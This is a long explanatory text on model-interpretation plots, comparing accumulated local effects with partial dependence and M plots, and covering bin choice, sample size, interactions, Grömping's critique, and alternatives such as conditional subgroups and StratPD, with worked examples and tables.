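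The true effect of x₁ has a slope of 1, so it rises by about 0.7 from the middle of the first step to the middle of the last. ALE recovers this rise because nearly all the cases with an x₁ close to a split also have an x₂ that leads to that split. PD averages each jump over all the cases, and most of them are in other branches of the tree, where the prediction doesn't change at that value of x₁. The full tree has many more splits, so its PD curve is not exactly this flat, but the same averaging shrinks its jumps.

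The neural networks in the second simulation made similar predictions near the data but different ones elsewhere, and ALE used only the similar predictions.

The true relationship in both simulations was additive, so the correct shape of each curve was known. The simulations show that ALE avoids errors from extrapolation, but they don't test how it handles interactions.

Apley also compared the two methods on 17,393 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. A neural network predicted the counts from 11 predictors, including month, temperature and "feeling temperature", which also reflects humidity and wind. The PD curve for feeling temperature kept rising even beyond 40°C, while the ALE curve rose until about 26°C and then fell. Apley prefers the ALE curve because few people enjoy cycling in extreme heat. This is reasonable, but nobody knows the true curve, and a plausible shape doesn't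 prove that a plot describes the model correctly. The stronger evidence is that the predictors are highly correlated, so the PD curve must rely on unrealistic combinations such as very hot hours in January.

Apley recommends reading an ALE curve as a chain of local effects. If the effect of x₁ is x₁² and there are ten equal bins between 0 and 1, the average changes are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. Each change describes the cases in one bin, and adding them up makes the overall shape easier to see. Even an accurate curve is easy to misread as showing what would happen to a single case if x₁ moved across its whole range while the other predictors stayed fixed. That would take the case far outside the data, where the model is unreliable even if the true relationship is additive.

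### A product of two predictors

PD, M and ALE plots give three different results for f = x₁ × x₂ when both predictors are standard normal with correlation r. The derivations use the fact that x₂ averages r × x₁ among cases with a given x₁.

For PD, x₂ averages zero over all cases, so the curve is x₁ × 0 = 0.

For the M plot, the average prediction at x₁ is x₁ × (r × x₁) = r × x₁². Since x₁² averages 1, the centred curve is r × (x₁² − 1).

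For ALE, the local effect of x₁ is x₂, which averages r × z among cases with x₁ = z. Accumulating these averages gives r × x₁²/2 plus a constant, and centring the curve gives r × (x₁² − 1)/2.

Apley gives the same formula, with the factor of one half, in the 2019 revision of his paper. Without this factor, the result would be identical to the M plot. The half appears because the M plot's slope, 2 × r × x₁, has two equal parts, and ALE includes only the local effect of x₁, which averages r × x₁. The other part is the cross effect of x₂, which arises because the prediction changes by x₁ for each unit of x₂, and x₂ tends to rise by r for each unit of x₁.

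The factor of one half also appears in the textbook chapter's example from the last section, f = (x₁ + 1) × x₂ with two identical predictors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The M plot contains the full x₁² term, while the centred ALE curve is (x₁² − 1)/2 + 1/3. The chapter mistakenly prints the 1/3 with a minus sign.

To check how well the curves for x₁ and x₂ together describe the model, we can add the two centred curves to the average prediction and compare the total with the model's predictions for real cases. The table uses a correlation of 0.9.

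| Method | Centred curve for x₁ | Height at x₁ = 2 | R² of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M plot | 0.9 × (x₁² − 1) | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| ALE | 0.45 × (x₁² − 1) | 1.35 | 0.98 |

The two ALE parabolas reproduce the product almost perfectly, because x₁ × x₂ is close to the average of x₁² and x₂² when the two predictors are nearly equal. The two M plots count the shared effect twice. But ALE's success depends on the strong correlation. Its R² is 0.55 at a correlation of 0.5 and zero with independent predictors, where PD's R² is also zero.

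A curve for x₁ alone cannot show that the effect of x₁ is positive when x₂ is positive and negative when x₂ is negative. Apley doubts that single-predictor effects mean much when the predictors are dependent and interact strongly, and advises looking at the interaction as well.

### Second-order plots and the decomposition

A *second-order ALE plot* shows the interaction between two predictors as a surface or contour map. The algorithm divides the plane into a grid of cells and runs the model for each case at the four corners of its cell. For a cell that runs from a to b in x₁ and from c to d in x₂, it then calculates a difference of differences:

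[f(b, d) − f(a, d)] − [f(b, c) − f(a, c)]

The first bracket is the effect of x₁ at the upper edge of the cell, and the second is its effect at the lower edge. If the two predictors don't interact, the brackets are equal and their difference is zero. The algorithm averages this difference over the cases in each cell and accumulates the averages in both directions. It then subtracts the surface's own single-predictor ALE curves and centres the result, so that only the interaction remains.

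For f = x₁ × x₂, the difference of differences is (b − a) × (d − c), the area of the cell. The finished surface for normal predictors is

x₁ × x₂ − r × (x₁² + x₂²)/2

With a correlation of 0.9, this surface has a standard deviation of only 0.19 among real cases, compared with 1.35 for the predictions. It reaches −7.6 at (2, −2), where real cases almost never occur. A contour map of the full square would therefore show a large interaction that hardly affects any real prediction.

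Apley's *decomposition theorem* connects the plots. Any prediction function is the sum of its average prediction, its single-predictor ALE curves, its second-order ALE surfaces and similar terms for larger groups of predictors. Each term contains only its own kind of effect. If an analyst treated a second-order surface as a model and drew its single-predictor ALE curves, they would all be flat. Apley proves that only one decomposition has this property. For the product with a correlation of 0.9, the terms are

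0.9 + 0.45 × (x₁² − 1) + 0.45 × (x₂² − 1) + [x₁ × x₂ − 0.45 × (x₁² + x₂²)]

and everything except x₁ × x₂ cancels.

A two-predictor PD plot looks quite different from a second-order ALE plot because it includes the separate effects of both predictors. The lecture slides *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot* compare the two for temperature and humidity in a model of bike rentals. The PD surface ranges from about 3,000 to 5,000 rentals, while the second-order ALE surface ranges only from about −100 to 300.

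A second-order surface leaves out the two predictors' separate effects, so its direction can be misleading. In Apley's bike rental model, the surface for hour and weather varied by about 110 rentals, almost as much as the curve for weather alone. Around midnight the surface rose as the weather got worse, because bad weather reduced predicted rentals by less than average at that hour. It reduced them at every hour, and by more than average during rush hour. Adding the two single-predictor curves to the surface shows this reduction, and ALEPlot can draw the surface with or without them. Apley concluded that a model in which hour and weather multiply each other might fit better.

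Correlated predictors leave some cells of a second-order plot's grid without any cases, a problem that single-predictor plots with quantile bins don't have. ALEPlot fills each empty cell with an average from the nearest cells that have data, and can mark the empty ones with black rectangles. Apley shows that the values chosen for empty cells outside the convex hull of the data don't affect the surface inside it, but values for empty cells within the hull can, so the marks are worth checking.

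A predictor that matters mainly through interactions can also look unimportant in its single-predictor curve. In the bike data, the working-day indicator had the smallest effect of the 11 predictors on its own, but Apley and Zhu ranked it second once they included interactions. Its strongest interactions were with hour and temperature.

That ranking used importance scores based on ALE. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, developed a version that covers interactions of every order. It adds up individual local effects along many paths through the data, rather than first averaging them at each x₁. The score is the variance of the resulting curves, so effects that would cancel in an average still count. For f = b₁ × x₁ + b₂ × x₂ with standard normal predictors, the score for x₁ is b₁² whatever the correlation.

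In experiments, the new scores ranked predictors much as standard methods did when the model extrapolated well, and were closer to the known truth when it extrapolated badly.

### Computing cost

An ALE curve needs two predictions per case, or 2n for n cases, however many bins there are. A PD curve with K grid points needs K × n. For a pair of predictors, ALE needs 4n predictions and PD needs K² × n.

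| Plot for the bike data (n = 17,393, K = 100) | Predictions for ALE | Predictions for PD | Time for ALE | Time for PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor | 34,786 | 1.7 million | under 1 second | about 5 seconds |
| Two predictors | 69,572 | 174 million | under 1 second | about 8 minutes |

Apley measured these times on an ordinary laptop. The gap widens with more data if the analyst also uses a finer grid, because when K grows in proportion to n, the computation for a single PD curve grows with the square of n, while the computation for ALE grows in proportion to n.

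Analysts can make PD faster by averaging over a random sample of the cases, and the newer algorithms for tree models described in the second section greatly reduce the time needed for exact PD. Five seconds for a single predictor is rarely an obstacle. Speed matters more for slow models and for interactions, since a model with 11 predictors has 55 pairs. At eight minutes each, PD plots for all 55 would take more than seven hours, compared with less than a minute for ALE.

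## Where are accumulated local effects plots unreliable or ambiguous?

The estimated curve in an ALE plot can be inaccurate, usually because the bins are too wide or contain too few cases. When correlated predictors interact, even an exact curve is hard to interpret, and statisticians disagree about whether it shows the right thing.

### Wide and narrow bins

The algorithm moves each case to both edges of its bin, so wide bins bring back some of the extrapolation that ALE is supposed to avoid. Quantile bins are widest at the ends of the range, where cases are scarce. In the running example of two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9, the largest x₁ among 1,000 cases is typically about 3.2. With ten quantile bins, the last one then runs from 1.28 to 3.2. Cases with an x₁ of 1.4 have an average x₂ of 1.26, and moving a case with these values to the upper edge creates the pair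 (3.2, 1.26). Real cases with an x₁ of 3.2 have an average x₂ of 2.88, which is higher by 3.7 times the standard deviation of x₂ at a fixed x₁.

Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer cases in each average. *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) shows both effects in a test comparing ordinary ALE with Differential ALE (DALE), the version based on derivatives.

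The test used a known formula instead of a fitted model. The formula is x₁ × x₂ + x₁ × x₃ when x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 1.2, with a steep penalty added when they differ by more. In the 1,000 cases, x₁ ran from 0 to 10, x₂ was x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, and x₃ was independent with a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated curves.

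| Number of bins | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 80.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| DALE | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

With a single bin, ALE moves every case from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 10. For a case with x₂ = 5, the penalty alone lowers the prediction by 330, whereas the true curve rises by about 40. DALE avoids this, but with one bin it can only produce a straight line, so it misses the bend in the true curve.

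With 40 bins, the two methods are equally inaccurate. The slope for x₁ includes x₃, and averaging x₃ over the 25 cases in a bin leaves a standard error of 20/√25 = 4, about as large as the average true slope. Using derivatives prevents extrapolation but doesn't reduce this noise.

### How many cases ALE needs

Heiß and colleagues separated the error that comes from the fitted model from the error that comes from drawing its curve with a limited number of cases. With n cases in K equally filled bins, the variance of the second kind of error is

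for PD: (1/n) × variance of the centred ICE curves at x₁

for ALE: (K/n) × sum of the variances of the differences within each bin up to x₁

Both are zero if x₁ doesn't interact with other predictors in the fitted model, because the ICE curves are then parallel and all the differences within a bin are equal.

The factor K matters most for models with jumps. Suppose a tree's prediction jumps by 1 at some value of x₁, but only for half of the cases. With 1,000 cases and 100 bins (K = 100), ALE estimates the average jump from ten cases, with a standard error of 0.5/√10 = 0.16. PD uses all 1,000 cases, so its standard error is 0.016. In a smooth model, narrower bins also make the differences smaller, which roughly cancels the factor K. When Heiß and colleagues applied ALE directly to a smooth test function, the error was close to K/n in small samples and moved towards 1/n in larger ones.

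The number of cases also affects a practical choice. Some analysts draw effect curves from held-out cases in case the model has overfitted its training data, but this leaves fewer cases for the curve. Heiß and colleagues compared three strategies with 1,250 cases:

- fit the model to all the cases and draw the curve from the same cases
- fit the model to 1,000 cases and draw the curve from the other 250
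- repeat the second strategy five times, holding out different cases each time, and average the five curves (cross-validation)

The table gives the mean squared error of the ALE curve for x₁ in their setting with a correlation of 0.9.

| Model | Training cases | 250 held-out cases | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned spline model | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Overfitted spline model | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
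| Tuned XGBoost | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The curves had about 100 bins, so with 250 cases each bin held 2.5 on average and about 8% were empty. For tuned XGBoost, drawing the curve from so few cases added a variance of 0.014 to ALE but only 0.0004 to PD. Cross-validation averages out much of this noise but doesn't remove the systematic error, probably because each of the five curves still comes from only 250 cases.

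Heiß and colleagues found that drawing the curves from training cases caused no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models. They consider training cases safe and often preferable, and recommend cross-validation as an alternative when a model may be overfitted. The held-out error of tuned XGBoost fell to 0.005 with 10,000 cases, 2,000 of them held out. These results exclude any error from overly wide bins, because the study used the same bins for the true curve.

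The XGBoost models' ALE errors are far smaller than their PD errors (about 0.3 and 0.2), but each error is relative to that method's own true curve. For x₁, the true PD curve is the straight line x₁, while the interaction with x₂ makes the true ALE curve x₁ + 0.45 × (x₁² − 1). The mean squared difference between the two is about 0.4. For an analyst who wants the straight line, XGBoost's distorted PD curve is therefore closer than a perfect ALE curve would be.

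When predictors are independent, partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) have the same true curve, but PD estimated it more accurately on a standard test function. The error in tuned XGBoost's curve for x₁ was 0.042 with PD and 0.141 with ALE, both from 250 held-out cases.

### Proposed repairs

RHALE, a 2023 extension of DALE, chooses the bins automatically. Good bins are wide where the local effect is nearly constant, so that each average includes many cases, and narrow where it changes. RHALE also shows how much the local effects vary around their average. Heiß and colleagues describe its choice of bins as a trade-off between bias and variance, but point out that its developers did not relate this trade-off to a known true effect.

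Chang and Chang propose a method called A2D2E, which keeps the bins of ordinary ALE but measures the slope at each case more carefully. It surrounds the case with a small cube that has one dimension for each predictor, and runs the model at every corner. The slope for x₁ is

(average prediction at the corners with high x₁ − average prediction at the corners with low x₁) / length of the cube's edge

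The algorithm averages these slopes within each bin, multiplies each average by the bin's width and adds up the results as usual. The corners give the most precise slopes if the model is roughly linear within the cube. Chang and Chang prove that the method's curve converges to the ALE curve as the bins get finer. Unlike DALE, the method doesn't need a derivative, so it works for trees.

In the test with the steep penalty, A2D2E's errors were within 0.02 of DALE's at every number of bins. A second test used nearest-neighbour models, which predict the average outcome of the most similar training cases. All six true functions were additive, so PD and ALE had the same true curves regardless of the correlation.

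| Correlation of x₁ with each other predictor | Functions where PD was more accurate than ALE | Functions where A2D2E was more accurate than ALE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| about 0.94 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| about 0.985 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Even at a correlation of 0.94, which Chang and Chang label "low dependence", ALE did no better overall than PD. The data sets had only 200 to 800 cases split into 40 bins, so the noise in ALE evidently offset much of what it gained by avoiding extrapolation. A2D2E reduced ALE's error by 4% to 32%.

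DALE did badly in this test, with errors about the same as those of a horizontal line, because nearest-neighbour predictions are flat between jumps and so have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The result doesn't show how DALE performs on smooth models. Chang and Chang also tested a smooth model, a Gaussian process, at 20 settings ranging from very wiggly to very flat. DALE's errors varied widely at the intermediate settings, while A2D2E was the most stable of the ALE-type methods. DALE uses the derivative at a single point, which picks up every small wiggle, whereas A2D2E's cube averages over some of them.

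The main drawback of A2D2E is the amount of computation it needs. With d predictors, it needs a prediction at each of the 2ᵈ corners of a cube for every case, while ordinary ALE needs two predictions per case for each predictor. The same corners can serve all the predictors, so the extra computation is modest for models with few predictors. For eight predictors and 500 cases, computing all the curves took 0.65 seconds with A2D2E and 0.22 seconds with ALE. With 20 predictors, each case would need more than a million predictions. Chang and Chang describe ALE as a competitive and less computationally demanding choice when neither the data nor the model makes extrapolation a serious problem.

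### A curve that describes no single case

These repairs don't change what an ALE curve means. For the running example with f = x₁ × x₂, the exact ALE curve is the parabola 0.45 × (x₁² − 1), which has the same height at x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2. Yet every case's ICE curve is a straight line. Raising x₁ from −2 to 2 increases the prediction by 7.2 for a case with x₂ = 1.8 and decreases it by 7.2 for a case with x₂ = −1.8. The left half of the parabola comes mostly from cases with negative x₂, and the right half mostly from cases with positive x₂.

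Showing the spread of the local effects, as RHALE does, helps only partly, because the spread within each bin doesn't show that the two ends of the curve describe different groups. At x₁ = 2, the local effects average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so nearly all cases there have a positive effect. The cases at x₁ = −2 have equally consistent negative effects. A reader could easily mistake this consistency for a sign that the curve describes most cases well.

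For a categorical predictor, the curve also depends on the order of the categories. Suppose categories A, B and C have equal numbers of cases, and x₂ is 0 for every case in A and B and 10 for every case in C. The model predicts 0 for A, x₂ for B and 2 × x₂ for C. The analyst calculates the step between two neighbouring categories by averaging the change in prediction over the cases in both. The curve is therefore 5 higher at C than at A if the order is A, B, C, but 10 higher if the order is A, C, B.

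| Order | Steps between neighbours | Height of C above A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A to B: 0; B to C: 5 | 5 |
| B, A, C | B to A: 0; A to C: 10 | 10 |

The model and the data are the same in both rows. If the categories have a natural order, such as levels of education, the choice of order is easy. Otherwise, the plot partly reflects the rule the software uses to arrange them. PD needs no order and puts C 6.7 above A, although it also requires predictions for combinations that don't occur in the data.

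### Is PD conceptually sounder?

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, argues that ALE has a basic flaw when correlated predictors interact. Her main example is the model

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5 × x₂ + 0.1 × x₁ × x₂

where x₁ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x₂ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Raising x₂ by 1 changes the prediction by −0.5 + 0.1 × x₁, which is 0.5 on average. The PD curve for x₂ is therefore a straight line with a slope of 0.5. The slope of the ALE curve uses the average x₁ among cases with the given x₂, so it depends on the correlation.

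| Correlation | ALE slope at x₂ = 40 | ALE slope at x₂ = 50 | ALE slope at x₂ = 60 | PD slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The same model's ALE curve can thus flatten, stay straight or steepen, depending on the population. In Grömping's view, ALE has the same flaw with slopes that M plots have with predictions. Second-order ALE plots then leave out the part of the interaction that the single-predictor curves already contain. She concludes that ALE plots are "defective".

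Apley had already discussed this behaviour when he introduced ALE, with f = x₁ × x₂ as his example. He argued that if the two predictors have a strong positive correlation, the effect of x₁ is mostly negative below zero and mostly positive above it, as in a parabola. PD's flat line does not show this. But he did not insist that the parabola is better, and he called the debate "largely academic" because nobody should interpret single-predictor curves on their own when interactions are strong. Grömping considers the defence flawed, since one could use a similar argument to excuse M plots for including the effects of correlated predictors.

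Grömping's comparison of ALE with M plots goes too far, however. If a model doesn't use x₁, its ALE curve for x₁ is flat, while the M plot can be steep. ALE mixes in a correlated predictor only when that predictor changes the effect of x₁. PD also depends on the population, though only through the marginal distribution. If x₁ averaged 5 instead of 10 in her example, the PD slope for x₂ would be zero.

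Apley's reply is reasonable advice, but it doesn't fully settle the matter either. Grömping points out that analysts usually look at single-predictor curves before they know which predictors interact, so these curves need to make sense even when there are interactions.

Her case for PD also assumes that the model's predictions are correct everywhere, and her own experiments show that the PD curve can be wrong when they are not. She simulated 2,000 cases from the formula above with a correlation of −0.9 and fitted two random forests. One considered a single random predictor at each split, and the other considered both. Each had an R² of 95.3%, but their mean squared errors across the whole range of both predictors, including the empty corners, were 336 and 133. For the first forest, the PD curve for x₂ was almost flat. The ALE curve rose through the middle of the range at roughly the correct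 average slope of 0.5, then declined slightly at both ends.

Neither curve matched its own theoretical target. Grömping acknowledges that PD has a severe extrapolation problem with such models. She recommends PD plots with ICE curves and dots for the actual cases, or separate PD curves for subgroups if the correlations are strong.

She also describes a way to approximate the PD curve by shuffling the x₁ column before calculating ALE. This works because shuffling removes the correlation between x₁ and the other predictors. It can save time with slow models, but it brings back PD's unrealistic combinations of predictor values.

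### Reading PD, M and ALE curves together

The three curves have different weaknesses, so comparing them can help. In their 2018 paper on M plots, Liu and colleagues recommend centring all three and drawing them in one graph.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three curves agree | The predictor has little correlation with others that matter to the model |
| PD and ALE agree, M differs | The predictor is correlated with others, but its own effect is mostly additive, and extrapolation hasn't distorted PD much |
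| PD and ALE differ | The predictor interacts with a correlated one, or extrapolation has distorted PD, or both |

The last pattern is the hardest to interpret. If the relationship is additive, the whole gap comes from bad predictions, but an interaction such as x₁ × x₂ creates a gap even if the model is exact.

Liu and colleagues found that both interaction and extrapolation can make PD and ALE curves differ, using simulations with neural networks trained on 100,000 cases. In one simulation, x₂ was −x₁ plus a little noise, and the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₁ × x₂ plus noise. The correct PD curve for x₁ is a straight line and the correct ALE curve is x₁ − 0.49 × x₁² plus a constant, so the two differ clearly because of the interaction alone. The network's PD curve was also slightly bent, which they attribute to extrapolation. The network's R² of 0.911 didn't reveal this error, since the noise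 limited even a perfect model to 0.912.

A more complicated simulation included a predictor, x₅, that had no effect on the outcome but was nearly the exact negative of x₃, which did affect it. The PD curve for x₅ should have been flat but wasn't. An interaction can't explain this, because the true outcome didn't depend on x₅. PD and ALE also differed for x₂, which interacted with its near-copy x₄, but Liu and colleagues could not tell whether extrapolation, the interaction or both caused the difference.

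They suggest using ICE curves to investigate such gaps. Dots on the curves mark the actual cases, and the slopes near the dots show how the model behaves close to the data. Slopes that differ between cases there suggest a real interaction. If the curves run parallel near their dots and diverge only farther away, extrapolation is the more likely cause.

PD and ALE curves can agree even when predictors are strongly correlated and interact, so agreement also needs careful interpretation. Grömping modelled the fuel economy of 392 cars with a random forest and with a linear model that included a few interactions. Both had an R² of about 88%. Engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90 and were among the predictors with the strongest interactions in the forest, yet the forest's PD and ALE curves were similar for all four predictors she plotted. The only large difference between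 the two curves was for horsepower in the linear model.

Her likely explanation is that the linear model extends its interaction to unusual combinations, such as high horsepower with a small engine, while the forest's predictions are nearly flat there. The forest's nearly flat extrapolation can therefore make its PD and ALE curves agree even when an interaction is present.

In other data sets, the choice between ALE and PD plots hardly affects the curves. Apley analysed 30,162 people from the 1994 US census with a boosted tree model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The ALE curve for age rose until about 50 and then declined. The curve for education had its largest steps at the bachelor's, master's and doctoral or professional degrees, and the curve for weekly working hours rose until about 50 hours. The PD plots were nearly identical, but each single-predictor PD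 curve took about nine minutes to compute, compared with nine seconds for ALE.

The model did contain interactions. Going from 35 to 80 hours a week raised the predicted log-odds of a high income by about 1.4 for a 25-year-old and by about 0.6 for a 75-year-old. But an interaction makes PD and ALE curves differ only if the interacting predictors are also dependent. The close match between the curves suggests that any dependence between age and working hours was too weak, or the interaction too small, to make them differ much.

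## What other methods keep the average within the data?

ALE avoids extrapolation by comparing predictions over small changes in x₁. Other methods group similar cases, fit simple curves to the model's predictions for real cases, or move correlated predictors together. Keeping PD but leaving the unrealistic points out of the average is simpler, but it fails.

### Averaging only the realistic part of each ICE curve

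An analyst could average ICE curves only where x₁ is within two standard deviations of its expected value given the other predictors, the parts Hooker and Mentch draw as solid lines. They warn that this could be strongly misleading because it attributes changes due to x₂ to x₁.

For the two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and the model f = x₂, which doesn't use x₁, every ICE curve for x₁ is a horizontal line at the case's value of x₂. For a case with an x₂ of 1.8, the line is solid from 0.75 to 2.49. At x₁ = 2, only cases with an x₂ between 1.25 and 3.19 have solid lines. These are about 10% of all cases, and the average height of their lines is 1.72.

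| Curve for x₁ when f = x₂ | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the solid parts | 0 | 0.82 | 1.72 |
| M plot | 0 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

As x₁ increases, cases with a low x₂ drop out and cases with a high x₂ come in, so the average rises although every line in it is flat. The result is almost an M plot, which is why Grömping advises against it. ALE essentially averages the slopes of the solid parts instead of their heights, which here would correctly give zero everywhere.

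### Groups in which the predictors are nearly independent

Another approach draws several curves and keeps the set of cases fixed along each one. Molnar, König and colleagues (2023) call it the conditional subgroup approach in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*. It has three steps.

1. Fit a decision tree that predicts x₁ from the other predictors. The model f plays no part in this step.
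2. Treat each leaf of the tree as a group.
3. Draw a PD curve for each group, averaging only over its own cases and only between its lowest and highest x₁.

If x₁ is independent of the other predictors within a group, all the altered cases in that group are realistic. In one of Molnar and colleagues' examples, x₁ has one distribution when x₂ is below 0.5 and another when it is above, so a single split at 0.5 makes the predictors exactly independent in both groups.

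With the two normal predictors, x₁ depends on x₂ everywhere, so no finite number of groups removes the dependence completely. Given enough data, a standard regression tree first splits at x₂ = 0 and then at about −0.98 and 0.98. The correlation is still 0.50 in each of the two middle groups and 0.68 in each outer group, but most of the extrapolation disappears. The table gives the average squared Mahalanobis distance, D², of the points used to compute the curves.

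| Number of groups | Average D² (real cases: 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary PD) | 10.5 |
| 2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.3 |

For f = x₂, the four group curves for x₁ are horizontal lines at −1.51, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.51. Their zero slopes correctly show that x₁ has no effect, and their different heights come from x₂. An M plot mixes the effects of x₁ and x₂ in one curve. For f = x₁ × x₂, the same four numbers are the slopes of the lines, so two lines fall and two rise. A reader can see the interaction from these lines, whereas PD gives a flat line and ALE a parabola.

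The tree splits only on predictors related to x₁, so it can miss interactions between x₁ and predictors unrelated to it. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues where x₃ reversed the effect of x₂, all the predictors were independent. Splitting on x₃ would not help a tree predict x₂, so rising and falling ICE curves would still cancel within each group.

Unnecessary splits add noise but do little other harm. Molnar and colleagues prove that if x₁ is independent of the other predictors, each group's curve has the same expected value as the ordinary PD curve. The group curve's variance is larger by a factor of the total number of cases divided by the number in the group, so splitting the data into four equal groups doubles the standard error.

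### How well the groups work on real data

Molnar and colleagues tested how well different methods preserve the joint distribution of the predictors. In each of 42 public data sets, they altered up to ten numeric predictors, one at a time. They then measured how far the altered data were from untouched cases and ranked eight options, including leaving the data alone, from best (lowest rank) to worst.

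| Way of altering the predictor | Average rank |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.50 |
| Shuffling within groups (transformation tree) | 3.51 |
| Knockoffs (artificial copies with the same correlations) | 3.70 |
| Shuffling within groups (standard tree) | 3.76 |
| Predicting the value from the other predictors and adding noise | 4.25 |
| Moving it to the edges of its ALE bin | 4.61 |
| Shuffling among all cases, as PD in effect does | 6.82 |
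| Shuffling within the leaves of a tree that predicts the outcome | 6.84 |

A transformation tree splits the data by differences in the whole distribution of x₁, not just in its average as a standard tree does. The trees in this comparison could have many leaves, which would make the plot unreadable. But trees with two levels of splits, and so at most four groups, already performed about as well as knockoffs.

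A second test measured how close each curve came to the model's predictions for new cases. For a random forest fitted to a wind data set, the mean squared error was 44.0 with PD, 43.4 with ALE and 26.5 with up to four groups. On the other five data sets, the groups did better or about the same.

The groups' advantage on this test has little to do with the effect of x₁. For f = x₂ and the two normal predictors, the error is 1 for the flat PD curve for x₁, 0.19 for an M plot, and 0.12 for the four horizontal lines. The lines have the lowest error because their heights contain information about x₂, even though they show no effect of x₁, just as the PD curve does.

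Molnar and colleagues also applied the method to a random forest that predicted daily bike rentals from weather and season, using 731 days of data. The PD and ALE curves for temperature both rose until about 25°C and then fell. The tree divided the days into four groups: winter days, spring and autumn days, dry summer days, and summer days with humidity above about 67%. Temperature had no effect on predicted rentals on humid summer days and a slightly negative effect on dry ones.

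The effect of season changed even more. Ordinary PD gave about 4,500 rentals in spring, summer and autumn and about 1,000 fewer in winter. When Molnar and colleagues grouped the days by temperature, predicted rentals differed much more between seasons, especially on cold days, and were similar only on hot days. Each group's plot included only the seasons that occurred at those temperatures, so none of them relied on predictions for freezing summer days.

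The approach works badly when x₁ depends on many predictors at once. If it depends on nine, splitting each of them once creates 2⁹ = 512 groups. Molnar and colleagues set a minimum of 30 cases per group, so this would require more than 15,000 cases, and it would produce too many curves to read. In a simulation of importance scores where x₁ was the sum of nine other predictors plus noise, the best grouping had about six times the error of the method that predicts x₁ and adds noise. More generally, *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) notes that researchers must assume the data can be separated into subgroups.

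### Choosing the groups by hand

Grömping proposes a simpler version, the *stratified PD plot*. The analyst chooses a predictor strongly correlated with the plotted one, divides its range into bands with equal numbers of cases, and draws a PD curve for each band over the values of the plotted predictor that occur in that band.

In her fuel economy example, she plotted predicted miles per gallon against engine displacement in five bands of horsepower. The prediction fell steeply as displacement increased among the least powerful cars, but the curve was nearly flat among the most powerful. Weight and the number of cylinders are closely correlated with both displacement and horsepower, so the horsepower bands partly control for them too. Stratifying by a single predictor helps less when the correlated predictors don't move together like this.

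Her simulated example shows that grouping can't correct a badly fitted model. With a correlation of −0.9, she divided the cases into quarters by x₁ and plotted the effect of x₂ for the less accurate of her two random forests. The curves rose in the top three quarters, as they should, but fell slightly in the bottom one. The average x₁ in that quarter is about 7.5, so the correct slope, −0.5 + 0.1 × x₁, is about 0.25. The stratified plot was still much more informative than the forest's almost flat PD curve.

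### Stratifying without a model

The methods so far explain a fitted model. Parr and Wilson (2019), in *Technical Report*, estimate a similar curve directly from the observed outcomes. Their method is intended for business analysts and scientists who want to know how x₁ affects an outcome but don't need a predictive model or lack the skills to build one.

Parr and Wilson's method, StratPD, fits a decision tree that predicts the outcome from all the predictors except x₁, but uses the tree only to group cases with similar values of those predictors. Within each leaf, it sorts the cases by x₁ and calculates the slope of the outcome between neighbouring values. It then averages the slopes from all the leaves that cover a given x₁ and accumulates these averages from left to right. Parr and Wilson compare it to a "model-free" ALE.

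The six-case table from the first section illustrates this if we treat its predictions as observed outcomes. The cases form three pairs, each with a single value of x₂. In the first pair, x₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the outcome from 0.02 to 0.06, a slope of 0.2. The other two pairs give slopes of 0.5 and 0.8. ALE found the same slopes, but no pair covers x₁ from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.7, so StratPD has no estimate there, though with more data the leaves would overlap.

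Parr and Wilson tested StratPD on 2,000 simulated people whose weight depended on height, education and pregnancy. Half were women, and half of the women were pregnant, which added 40 pounds. A random forest predicted weight with an R² of 0.999. But PD, ALE and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) all estimated the effect of pregnancy at 30 pounds. All three used the forest's predictions for pregnant men. ALE did so because a yes-or-no predictor has only one step, so it moves every case across that step, including the men. The version of StratPD for categories compared pregnant women with similar women who were not pregnant and found the correct 40 pounds.

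In a sample of 20,000 bulldozer sales, all these methods gave similar curves for the effect of year of manufacture on price. Their agreement is reassuring, although nobody knows the true effect.

StratPD has a form of omitted variable bias when other predictors still vary within its leaves. Suppose the outcome is x₂, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.3 within the leaves, cases with a higher x₁ also tend to have a higher x₂, and StratPD gives x₁ a slope of about 0.3 instead of zero. Conditional subgroups don't have this bias, because each case keeps its own x₂ while x₁ changes. Imperfect subgroups cause extrapolation instead.

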